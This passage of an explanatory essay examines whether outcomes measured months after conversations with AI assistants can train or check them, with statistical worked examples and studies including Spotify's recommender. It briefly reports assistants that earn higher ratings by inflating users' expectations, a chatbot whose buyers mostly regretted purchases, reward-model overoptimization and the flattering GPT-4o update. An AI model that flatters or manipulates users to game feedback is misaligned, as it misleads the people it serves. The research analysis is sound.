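# Outcomes measured months later: using them to train AI assistants or to check them

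## What a late outcome is, and the ways to use it

A late outcome is a result for the user that somebody measures weeks or months after a conversation with an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A person who asks in January for a running plan finds out in April whether they can run ten kilometres, and a person who takes advice to leave a job may be glad or sorry six months later. Companies train assistants partly by scoring their replies, but almost all of those scores arrive within seconds or days, too early to reflect much of what users care about. A company that collects late outcomes can train its models to improve them, or it can keep them out of training and use them to judge its models. The choice is not obvious, because late outcomes come slowly and depend on a great deal besides the assistant.

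### Training with rewards

An assistant starts as a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Several further stages of training, including reinforcement learning, turn it into something that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The model receives a prompt, which is the user's request, and writes some replies. Each reply gets a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another prompt.

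A program can score replies to some requests, by comparing a sum with the known answer or by running the code the model wrote. These checks don't work for a request like "how do I tell my sister I can't come to her wedding?", and training produces far too many of these replies for people to score. Companies therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a reply is, and use its predictions as the reward during training.

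Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the usual recipe. Human raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each reply a number, r, and turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices. The model can then score any new reply in a moment, without human involvement. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and then 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

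The method more or less requires quick scores, because each update changes the model, and a score that arrives long afterwards describes a reply that the current model might no longer give. The standard mathematics also leaves out later events, such as what happens to the user over the next three months. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the score covers that reply as a whole.

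A reward model only approximates what raters like, which in turn only approximates what is good for the user. Overoptimization means training so hard on an imperfect measure that the measure rises while the thing it stands for falls. The common precaution is to maximise the average reward minus β times the model's distance from its starting point, where a larger β keeps the model closer to that point. This limits how far training can exploit a flaw in the reward model, but it doesn't remove the flaw.

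### What counts as late

Fast signals are those available within seconds to days, such as a thumbs-up, a rater's preference or a grader's score. Some are easy to mistake for late outcomes because something about them is long.

A coding agent may work for hours on a program, which tests can then check in a minute or two. More computers can run a thousand such tasks at once, and faster computers can finish each task sooner. But if the outcome is whether someone has given up smoking after three months, more or faster computers don't shorten the wait.

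A rating at the end of a very long conversation is also a fast signal, since the user gives it before acting on the advice. In *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between having many turns and spanning a long time. In their example, a user brings up signs of mental-health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation, but over ten weekly sessions it may mean that the person is getting worse, even though the amount of text is similar. Over months, a user's goals also shift, and events unrelated to the assistant intervene.

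Forecasts are the third case. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four replies to a post from someone seeking advice. The instructions asked them to imagine the person following the advice consistently for the next few months. This probably draws out more careful judgements than asking which reply they like. But the raters are still predicting the outcome, because they finish ranking the same day, before anyone has followed the advice.

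### Why anyone would wait for it

Users apparently act on what assistants tell them, so late outcomes can depend partly on the assistant. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which *Tailored to you* (2026) cites, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

An immediate rating can mislead systematically. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice before acting on it is rating a forecast of how things will go, which the advice has influenced. An assistant can then earn a higher rating by improving the result or by raising the person's expectations, and training rewards both equally.

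They tested this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see the features of the goods and the customer could not. They trained one version of a small model on preferences formed right after the chat and another on preferences formed once the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customers during training. Then 200 people recruited online used one version or the other. The version trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the chat and 2.65 once people learned whether the product met their needs. The version trained on later feedback scored 3.69 and then 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the later-feedback version.

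A company with only the first pair of ratings, 3.74 against 3.69, would have seen no reason to prefer the version that served people better. But "later" in this experiment meant minutes later, and the goods were imaginary, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise but doesn't measure how large it is in ordinary use.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, looked for the same gap in people's everyday use of AI assistants. They built a browser extension, BITE, that detected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics likely to lead to action, such as shopping, travel or homework. A pop-up asked the user to rate the reply on five-point scales. The extension then compared the emails the user opened with those earlier conversations. If an email was on the same topic as a conversation, and the words they shared made up more than half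 of the distinct words in the two combined, a second pop-up showed the old exchange and asked for a new rating. For example, an email confirming a hotel booking could bring up last week's conversation about where to go.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework and assignments, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Many of the second ratings differed from the first:

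| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | Average change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Ratings of relevance changed in about three quarters of the pairs and ratings of trust in more than half, mostly for the worse. Only the change in trust was statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold, and five independent tests at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm nearly a quarter of the time if there were no real changes.

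The 71 pairs are also not 71 independent pieces of evidence. If each conversation counted separately, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be overwhelming evidence. But the p-value is .068, which is what the usual approximation of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the test used here, gives when four people all move in the same direction. So Gebreegziabher and colleagues probably compared people rather than conversations, which is the right approach but means the result rests on a handful of people's opinions.

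The interviews are more informative about why ratings changed. One participant had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another consulted several papers after discussing a school project and raised the ratings. A third became warier of the assistant's flattering tone because the surveys kept asking about it, so the surveys themselves may have caused some of the drop. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they never measured how the users' tasks turned out.

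By the definition above, a second judgement after 44 hours is still a fast signal. The study makes it plausible that people judge advice differently once they have used it, but it could not test whether judgements keep changing over three months or whether they match what happened to the person. Companies have some reason to take the question seriously. OpenAI blamed its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

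### An example with numbers

Suppose an assistant advises people on personal goals such as learning to swim, paying off a credit card or finishing a thesis. Ninety days after their first conversation, users report in a survey how much of their goal they have reached, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

The standard deviation of users' answers is 25 points, so if the average is 50 and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 25 and 75. The company has two model versions. A model version is a candidate or released state of the assistant that the company compares with others as a whole. Users of the newer version truly do better, by 1.25 points on average. The effect size is that difference divided by the standard deviation between individuals, which is 1.25 / 25 = 0.05 SD. 60% of users answer the survey.

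An effect of 0.05 SD is too small to notice when comparing individual users, but it adds up over many people. Between two randomly chosen users, one of each version, the user of the newer version has the higher score about 51.4% of the time. An average gain of 1.25 points would result if one user in eighty went from no progress at all to complete success, which is 12,500 people among a million users.

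The 60% may be too high. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and only 439 of them (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year later. Ninety days is a shorter gap, but in either case the people who don't respond are unlikely to be a random selection. Somebody who gave up on swimming in the second week will probably ignore a survey about swimming, so the answers make the assistant look better than it is. A comparison between two versions of the assistant is still fair as long as the same kinds of people drop out of both groups.

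### Four uses, and a mixture

Once the company has its 90-day scores, it can do quite different things with them.

A developer can use late outcomes as a direct reward, so that training raises the outcome score itself. If a user reports 80, the replies that user received get a reward of 80, and training makes replies of that sort more likely. The score replaces the reward model's number in the ordinary training loop. Mitchell and colleagues favour something close to this. They object that current reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences, and they propose converting long-term measurements into constraints on training or into a numerical reward.

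Model selection requires much less of the data, because no individual score has to be traced back to a particular reply. The company assigns users at random to the older or the newer version, waits 90 days, compares the two averages and releases the version with the higher one. OpenAI already runs comparisons like this, known as A/B tests, on a small number of users before a release, but it judges the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. To select on late outcomes, the company would measure those outcomes and wait longer for the results.

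In an audit, the company or an outside body checks whether a version already released is helping or harming its users compared with something else. The comparison may come from a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on an older or different version for months so that lasting effects can show. In the example, an audit might find that users of the released version achieve less of what they set out to do than the holdout group does. How to respond is a separate decision, and withdrawing the version is only one option.

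Reward-model validation uses late outcomes to test the reward model rather than the assistant. The reward model scores the conversations on the first day. Ninety days later, the company can check whether high scores were followed by high attainment, or whether the version that the reward model scored higher was also the one whose users got further towards their goals. If neither holds, training with the reward model has been pushing the assistant towards something other than the users' goals.

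In the last three uses, the late outcome is a check, meaning that it is used to judge a model or a reward model and not to train one. The line between checking and training is not perfectly sharp, because a company that picks the better of two versions every quarter is also pushing its assistant towards higher survey scores. But each choice uses very little information about the users, only which version won, whereas a direct reward uses every user's score.

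In the mixed case, the company can use past users' conversations and 90-day scores to train a model that predicts, from a new conversation or the user's first few days, where that user will stand at day 90. This predictor then supplies the reward immediately. It differs from other reward models only in that it learned from users' later outcomes instead of raters' choices. Liang and colleagues go further by having a language model simulate the outcome, so there is no wait at all. In both arrangements, training raises an estimate of the late outcome, and users benefit only to the extent that the estimate stays accurate for the new kinds of reply that training produces.

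## How delay limits the number of rounds, and noise the size of effect that can be seen

In each round, a company releases a version of the model, measures its outcomes and changes the model in response. If it waits 90 days for each result, it can complete at most four rounds a year, compared with 52 if feedback arrives weekly. Four is optimistic because it assumes that enrolling users, analysing their answers and retraining the model take no time. If these jobs add a month to each round, the company can complete only three a year.

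### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one result takes to arrive, and throughput is how many results arrive per week. A company can spend money to increase throughput, by enrolling more users or testing more versions at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome measured at 90 days.

This matters when the company needs one result to decide what to try next. Suppose it wants to find the best of 16 settings for how bluntly the assistant points out problems with a user's plan. Suppose also that users do better as bluntness rises to some point and worse beyond it. The company can compare the two middle settings, discard the half of the range on the losing side, and repeat. If every comparison gives a clear answer, this takes four comparisons and about a year. The company could also test all 16 settings at once and finish in 90 days, using 16 groups of users instead of eight.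 But a parallel test only covers options the company thought of in advance. If the results suggest a new idea, testing it takes another 90 days.

The company can also raise throughput by running overlapping cohorts, each a group of users who start at the same time. If it enrols a new cohort every week, it waits 13 weeks for the first result and then receives one every week. Latency is still 90 days, so each result describes an old version. If the company also released a new version every week, it would learn how version 1 had done just as it was releasing version 14.

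The company could easily overcorrect. Suppose version 1 is too encouraging, and users take on goals they can't reach. The company finds out in week 14 and tones down version 14. The result in week 15 is for version 2, which was just as encouraging, as were the versions behind the next 11 results. If the company toned the assistant down each time, it would make 13 corrections for one fault before it saw the effect of the first. People make the same mistake with a shower that is slow to warm up, turning the tap until the water scalds them. The company can avoid this by keeping track of corrections that have not yet reached the results, but then 12 of the 13 results mostly confirm a fault it has already tried to fix.

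Major versions can also follow each other within 90 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Someone who started using Opus 5 on its first day may well have switched when Opus 5.5 came out, and an outcome measured at day 90 would then reflect 60 days with one model and 30 with the other. Outside researchers may not know about such changes. In the year-long study of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, the researchers could not see the company's model updates, so they could not tell whether the service had changed between their two surveys.

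A result for Opus 5 could still be useful after 22 September, because it probably applies to Opus 5.5 too if the two models share the habits that help or hinder users. But the company would have to assume this until it had repeated the 90-day measurement on Opus 5.5, which would take until 21 December at the earliest.

### How many people a comparison needs

The results are noisy as well as slow to arrive. In the example of the assistant for personal goals, the newer version's true gain of 1.25 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 25 points between individuals. Most of that variation comes from events unrelated to the assistant, such as an illness, a new baby or a swimming pool closing for repairs. Random assignment gives the two groups similar but not equal shares of such events, so their averages would differ somewhat even if the versions were identical.

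The standard error measures how large these accidental differences tend to be. With n answers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations.

By convention, researchers treat a difference as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. They usually also want an 80% chance of passing this threshold if the effect is real. The observed difference scatters around the true one, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors too low. The true effect size d must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

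d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of answers needed in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.05, this comes to about 6,280 answers per version, using the unrounded constants. Because only 60% of users answer the survey, the company must enrol about 10,470 people per version. The standard error is then 0.45 points, and an observed difference must exceed 0.87 points to count as significant.

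| True effect (SD) | In points on the 100-point scale | Answers per version | People enrolled per version, if 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 175 | 290 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1,570 | 2,620 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,280 | 10,470 |
| 0.025 | 0.625 | 25,120 | 41,860 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 157,000 | 261,600 |

To detect an effect half as large, the company needs four times as many people, because it must halve the standard error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of people.

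A comparison that is too small can give a misleading result as well as miss a real difference. With 1,000 answers per version, the company would have only a 20% chance of a significant result, and a 13% chance that the worse version came out ahead. Any significant result in favour of the better version would show a gain of at least 2.2 points, because a smaller gain would not be significant. Even a 2.2-point gain is nearly twice the real one, so the company would overestimate the improvement.

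Noise also makes each round longer, because more people have to be enrolled. A company with 5,000 new users a week who agree to take part can enrol the 20,940 people it needs for both versions in about four weeks. With 500 a week it needs 42 weeks, and the last of them reach day 90 more than a year after the start. A company with a fixed number of participants has to choose between running more rounds and detecting smaller effects. Suppose 84,000 users take part each year. One annual round could detect an effect of 0.025 SD, four rounds could each detect 0.05 SD, and 52 weekly rounds could each detect only effects of 0.18 SD or more. So even if goal attainment after 90 days could be known immediately, weekly rounds would miss most improvements of a realistic size.

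The company can remove some of the noise by recording how far along users are at the start. If that measurement correlates at r with the final score, adjusting for it multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 − r². The adjustment is worth making, but with a correlation of 0.5 it reduces the answers needed per version by only a quarter, from 6,280 to 4,710.

### How large the effects tend to be

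The numbers above depend heavily on d, and few studies have measured how much an assistant changes people's lives over months. Judging by the available trials, the difference in effect between two versions will probably often be small.

In the trial reported in *Tailored to you*, people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either no prior information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations or a summary of a survey they had filled in. Researchers at Google DeepMind planned for 380 people in each of the three groups so that they could detect an effect of 0.30 SD. This is more than the 175 given by the formula above because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detection and set a stricter threshold to allow for testing several outcomes.

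The final analysis covered 992 people. Those whose chatbot had the survey summary felt slightly more regret about what they had shared or decided than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the difference of 0.13 SD was not significant. With about 330 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the true effect could be zero or an increase in regret more than five times as large as the effect in the example. A null result from a trial this size is therefore weak evidence that two versions are equally good for people.

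Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found larger effects, but they compared an app with no app. They gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach, and put the rest on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive emotions than those without it, by 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six. The researchers found no significant effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress. About 350 students answered the last survey, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD, so the trial could easily have missed smaller benefits or harms.

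Some of the gain may also come from taking part in something new, because the students on the waiting list were given no other activity in its place. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Even if the estimates are right, the difference in outcomes between two versions of Flourish would presumably be much smaller than the difference between using Flourish and using nothing.

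A much larger experiment on social media gives a better idea of how a change in software affects wellbeing. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

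Staying off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average effect of 0.27 SD for psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness.

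Giving up Facebook for five extra weeks is a big change for someone who would otherwise spend most of an hour there every day. Updates to an assistant usually change less, so an effect of 0.05 SD on general wellbeing may be too much to expect. But people spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, which may have affected them in much the same way. The assistant in the example also gives advice on one goal, so it could affect progress towards that goal more than general mood. An effect of 0.05 SD seems reasonable to plan for, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would change the number of people needed by a factor of four.

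Small studies of giving up social media have produced widely different estimates. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave it up for at least a week, with a precision-weighted average effect of 0.11 SD. The lowest estimate, 0.02 SD, came from a trial with 151 people, and the highest, 0.47 SD, from one with 140. The trials differed in what people gave up, but with about 70 people in each group the standard error is 0.17 SD, so chance could explain much of the gap. The confidence interval for the large Facebook experiment runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD.

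The same experiment shows why the company should run both versions at the same time. People in the control groups felt worse around the election than in September or December, by 0.07 to 0.09 SD, which was more than the effect of leaving Facebook. If a company gives every user the new version on the same day, it can only compare people who started before that day with people who started after it, and the difference in timing could likewise matter more than the new version. For example, users who set themselves goals in early January may differ from those who start in April by more than 1.25 points, whichever version they get.

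Some late outcomes are far noisier than moods or survey scores. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online advertisements to randomly chosen people. In a typical retail campaign, the average person spent $7 with the retailer over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a great deal. To earn an excellent return of 25%, the campaign had to raise spending by $0.35 per person, or 0.0047 standard deviations.

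Detecting this effect would take about 720,000 people per group, according to the formula. Lewis and Rao calculate that a test with 200,000 people in total would miss a campaign this profitable 74% of the time, even with a more lenient threshold for significance. The median confidence interval for the return across the 25 experiments was about 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50% loss and a 50% gain.

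Savings, job changes and hospital stays are probably more like purchases than moods, since most people's figures barely change in 90 days and a few people's change a lot. A score from 0 to 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, but an amount of money has no such limit. A company can therefore detect an effect with far fewer people if it asks about progress on a scale, provided the scale still captures what users care about.

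### People who never answer

Attrition is the loss of participants between the start of a study and its last measurement. Part of its cost is simple arithmetic. If only 37% of users answered the 90-day survey, as in the Character.AI study, the company would have to enrol about 16,900 people per version instead of 10,470. Losses differed widely between the four studies, all of which rewarded people for taking part:

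| Study | Time of last survey | Reward | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | Day 5 | $20 an hour, and $4 for finishing | 9.75% |
| Allcott and colleagues | About 8 weeks | At least $20 for the last survey | 10% (Facebook), 13% (Instagram) |
| Cachia and colleagues | Week 6 | Course credit | 26% and 30% in the two groups |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 12 months | $10 for the last survey | 62.9% |

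These figures leave out the people who never joined. Meta invited 10.6 million users to the Facebook experiment, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the sample. This makes it less certain that the result applies to everyone else, though it doesn't make the comparison between the groups unfair.

The passage of time explains less of the loss in the Character.AI study than the table suggests. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and 59.5% of the original 1,182 were no longer active there a year later. Of the roughly 480 who could still be reached, 439 (about nine in ten) returned. A company would have a similar problem with users who delete their accounts, though it could keep the email addresses of those who agree.

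The people who returned for the second survey were not typical of those who took the first. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use in the first survey, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. The odds doubled with each standard deviation of past work on Prolific, so experienced survey-takers were overrepresented in the second survey.

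Since happier people were less likely to return, respondents' average wellbeing would have fallen between the surveys even if nobody's had changed. In the goal example, people who give up tend to ignore the survey, so the bias probably runs the other way. Its direction is therefore hard to know in advance. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from the first survey and adjusts the later results for it. As they acknowledge, it can't remove bias from differences they did not measure. For example, if people dropped out because of something that happened during the year, the first survey may contain no information about it.

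Even a randomised comparison between versions can mislead, because a better version may change who answers the survey. Suppose that 60% of the older version's users answer, with an average score of 56. The same sorts of people answer in the newer version's group and average 57.25, so the true gain is 1.25 points. But the newer version also keeps more discouraged users, so an additional 2% of its users answer, with an average of 20. This lowers the newer version's overall average to 56.05, and the company would conclude that the new version had made almost no difference, partly because it had kept more of the users who were struggling most.

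Allcott and colleagues had a gap of about this size, since people in the group paid to stay away for six weeks were roughly two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. To see how much this could affect their results, they calculated Lee bounds. This method removes the surplus answers from the group that responded more, discarding its highest scores in one calculation and its lowest in another, which gives the least and most favourable estimates. It assumes that the treatment didn't make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. The least favourable estimate of the effect on the combined score stayed above zero for Facebook but not for Instagram.

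In the goal example, 2 of every 62 answers for the newer version are surplus, or 3.2%. If scores follow a bell curve, discarding that share from the top or the bottom shifts the average by about 1.9 points. An observed gain of 1.25 points could then reflect anything from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 3.1, and enrolling more people would not narrow this range.

A gap in response rates is less likely to erase a larger effect. In the Flourish trial, 74% of one group and 70% of the other answered the last survey. By the same calculation, this wider gap could shift the result by about 0.12 SD, leaving at least 0.21 of the 0.33 SD. For an effect of 0.05 SD, the bounds reach zero once response rates differ by about 1.2 percentage points. The company should compare the two response rates before it looks at the scores, and spend some of its budget on reminders and payments instead of extra users.

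## Late outcomes as direct rewards

When a company uses the 90-day score as a direct reward, it trains the assistant to raise that score. The score is measured three months after the first conversation and covers everything the assistant wrote in between.

### One score for 200 replies

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly relies on some form of policy gradient. The policy is the model's way of choosing replies, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the model's internal settings so that the average reward rises. Suppose a user receives m replies over 90 days and then reports a score Y. The simplest update is

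change in settings = α × (Y − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

Here g₁ is the direction that makes the first reply more likely, g₂ is the direction for the second, and so on. The step size α is small, so that no one user changes the model much. The baseline b is usually the average score, so above-average scores make the replies more likely and below-average scores make them less likely.

A user who is learning to swim might exchange 200 messages with the assistant and then report a score of 80, when the average is 50. The software multiplies all 200 directions by +30. One of those replies may have persuaded her to book lessons, and another may have given her the wrong opening hours for the pool, but the update makes both more likely because her score alone doesn't distinguish them. The difference emerges only over many users, because helpful replies turn up slightly more often in the histories of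 people who did well.

When a program can check the answer, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a good way to reduce noise. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. A hard problem lowers every attempt's score, so its difficulty cancels out. This doesn't work for the swimmer, because the model could write eight different replies to her first message, but she lives through the next three months only once, after reading one of them. The baseline has to come from other people, whose jobs, families and pools differ from hers. Adjusting for how far along each user was at the start removes only some of this variation.

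### What the spreading costs

Suppose a version of the assistant that always ends its replies with one concrete next step raises users' scores by 1.25 points, or 0.05 SD, compared with a version that never does. If each user gets one of these versions for the full 90 days, the company needs 6,280 answers per version, or about 12,600 in total, to detect the effect of this one habit.

Now suppose the model varies the habit from reply to reply, as it would in ordinary training, where it explores by choosing its words partly at random. For simplicity, assume that each reply has an independent 50% chance of including a next step, and that each next step adds the same amount, 1.25 / 200 = 0.00625 points. The average user gets 100 next steps, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or about 7, so about two thirds of users get between 93 and 107.

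Almost everybody has therefore had nearly the same treatment. A user whose number of replies with extra next steps is one standard deviation above average gains 0.044 points over the average user, while unrelated events produce a standard deviation of 25 points. If each user gets one version throughout, everyone is 100 replies from the midpoint, a difference of 0.625 points. That signal is √200, or about 14, times larger. Since the number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, varying the habit within each user's replies takes 200 times as many users.

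In general, with the same thresholds as before, the total number of answers is

N = 4m(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For m = 1 this gives the usual 12,600, and for m = 200 it gives 2.5 million. With a 60% response rate, the company would have to enrol about 21,000 people in the first case and 4.2 million in the second to learn the same thing.

The result depends on how the habit varies, as the table shows for an effect of 0.05 SD and 200 replies.

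| How the habit varies | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|
| One setting per user for all 90 days | 12,600 |
| A new random setting each week | 163,000 |
| Varies by reply, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of a user's replies | 120,000 |
| Varies independently in every reply | 2.5 million |

Assuming that replies are independent is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can see its earlier replies tends to continue in the same style. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes some users' histories noticeably different from others'. But the estimate could also be too optimistic, because including a next step may help only when users come to expect one every time. In that case, randomly mixing replies with and without a next step will show little or no benefit, however many people take part.

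The assumption that all replies matter equally is less important than it looks. Suppose only five of the 200 replies affect the result. If the company doesn't know which five, the other 195 still add noise to the update, and it still needs 2.5 million answers. If it does know, for instance because only the replies that set up the user's plan matter, it can leave out the rest and needs only about 63,000. Attributing the result to the right replies therefore cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 40, but the 90-day score doesn't show which replies those are.

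A defender of direct rewards can answer that the comparison is unfair, because a gradient carries information about many habits at once. Data from the same 2.5 million users would also show the effects of humour, questions, warnings and a thousand other habits, if these vary separately. A company that tested one habit at a time, with 12,600 new users for each, would run out of users after about 200 tests.

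This is an advantage over testing one habit at a time, but consistent versions can have it too. The company could give each user a random combination of habits and keep it fixed for 90 days. Each habit, such as humour or warnings, would be given to half the users, so every user would contribute to every estimate. The same 12,600 or so answers would then be enough to estimate the effect of each of many habits, with some extra to cover the variation that the other habits cause. Learning about many habits together therefore doesn't remove the factor of 200, which comes from changing the treatment within a person's three months.

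When the company trains on these estimates, a single gradient step need not be statistically significant, because small errors in different directions tend to cancel over thousands of steps. But with a 90-day wait, the company gets only four batches of fresh results a year. Although it can take many small steps within a batch, they all share the same chance errors, which don't cancel.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) make a closely related argument about game-playing programs and simulated robots in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They show that when individual actions have little correlation with the final result, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Their alternative, evolution strategies, makes small random changes to the model's settings, plays a whole game with the altered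 model, and then moves the original settings towards the changes that scored well. It adds this randomness only once per game, so the corresponding variance doesn't grow with the game's length. Using this method to train an assistant would mean giving each user a slightly different model and keeping it unchanged for three months.

A drawback of evolution strategies is that, in the general case, the number of steps grows with the number of settings in the model, because random changes explore only one direction at a time in a space with a dimension for each setting. Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the model, since many settings may do the same job. In their experiments on Atari games, evolution strategies matched the final performance of A3C, an established policy-gradient method, on most games but used three to ten times as much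 data. Training still took only about an hour because many processors played in parallel. Developers can also track many users in parallel, but each batch of outcomes still takes 90 days.

### Spotify's podcast recommender

Spotify nevertheless used late outcomes to improve its podcast recommendations, changing them to favour shows that people would still be playing two months later (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*).

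The old system recommended the show that a user was most likely to try. The new one multiplied that probability by the value of a first listen:

score = probability of listening now × (1 + expected number of days the user returns)

As an invented example, suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history series and would return to it on nine days. The old system picks the interview show. The new one scores the interview show 0.3 and the history series 0.6, so it picks the history series.

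To predict how often listeners would return to a show, Spotify looked at people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which they played it again. It then fitted a model that predicts this count from a listener's tastes. Spotify already had these results in its records, so it didn't have to wait 60 days to build the first version of the system.

In the first experiment, each user in 12 countries or regions received a single recommendation on the app's home screen, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, all the systems tested chose the same show. Among the rest, the new system led fewer people than the old one to try the recommended show, but it increased minutes spent with the show by 81% and days of listening by 32%. The second experiment changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, users were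 listening to 1.7% more podcasts in total, and 5.4% more users had found a show they stuck with.

Total listening is the stricter measure, because an 81% gain for one show could come entirely from time people would have spent on another. The 1.7% rise in total listening indicates that at least some of the gain was new listening. It is unclear whether people were better off for it, since neither experiment included a question about that.

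This success depended on avoiding the plain direct reward. Maystre and colleagues also tested judging a single recommendation by everything the user listened to over the next 60 days. Even with a sample of 2.56 million, they could not distinguish the old system from the new one. The standard error was over 350 times larger than with their own method, so the broader measure would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise. The effect of one recommendation was too small to detect among two months of other listening, much as the effect of one reply is among 200.

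They reduced the noise in two ways that are hard to apply to free text. First, they counted only later listening to the recommended show. This was reasonable because very few people found the show any other way. When Spotify chose a show for a user but didn't display it, the user was about ten times less likely to discover it. If an assistant suggests a way to revise for an exam, no separate measurement shows how much of the final mark came from that suggestion.

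Second, thousands of people can discover the same podcast. In the experiment, the median show had 7,000 earlier discoveries that could be used to estimate its lasting appeal. An assistant almost never writes the same long reply twice, and a reply that suits one person's history may make no sense given another's. The company could group replies into types, such as "suggests a weekly schedule", and track whether users keep to their schedules. That would make the problem more like Spotify's, but the reward would cover only the parts of the advice that someone had thought to classify.

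Spotify's system is also close to the mixed case, because a model trained on past outcomes supplies the score when the system makes a choice. The system came from one large, carefully designed improvement to the existing one, not from repeated 60-day updates.

### Sepsis and the shrinking sample

Hospitals keep years of records about treatments and deaths, which seem to offer another way to avoid waiting for outcomes. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used such records to train a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, the program chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It received a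 reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

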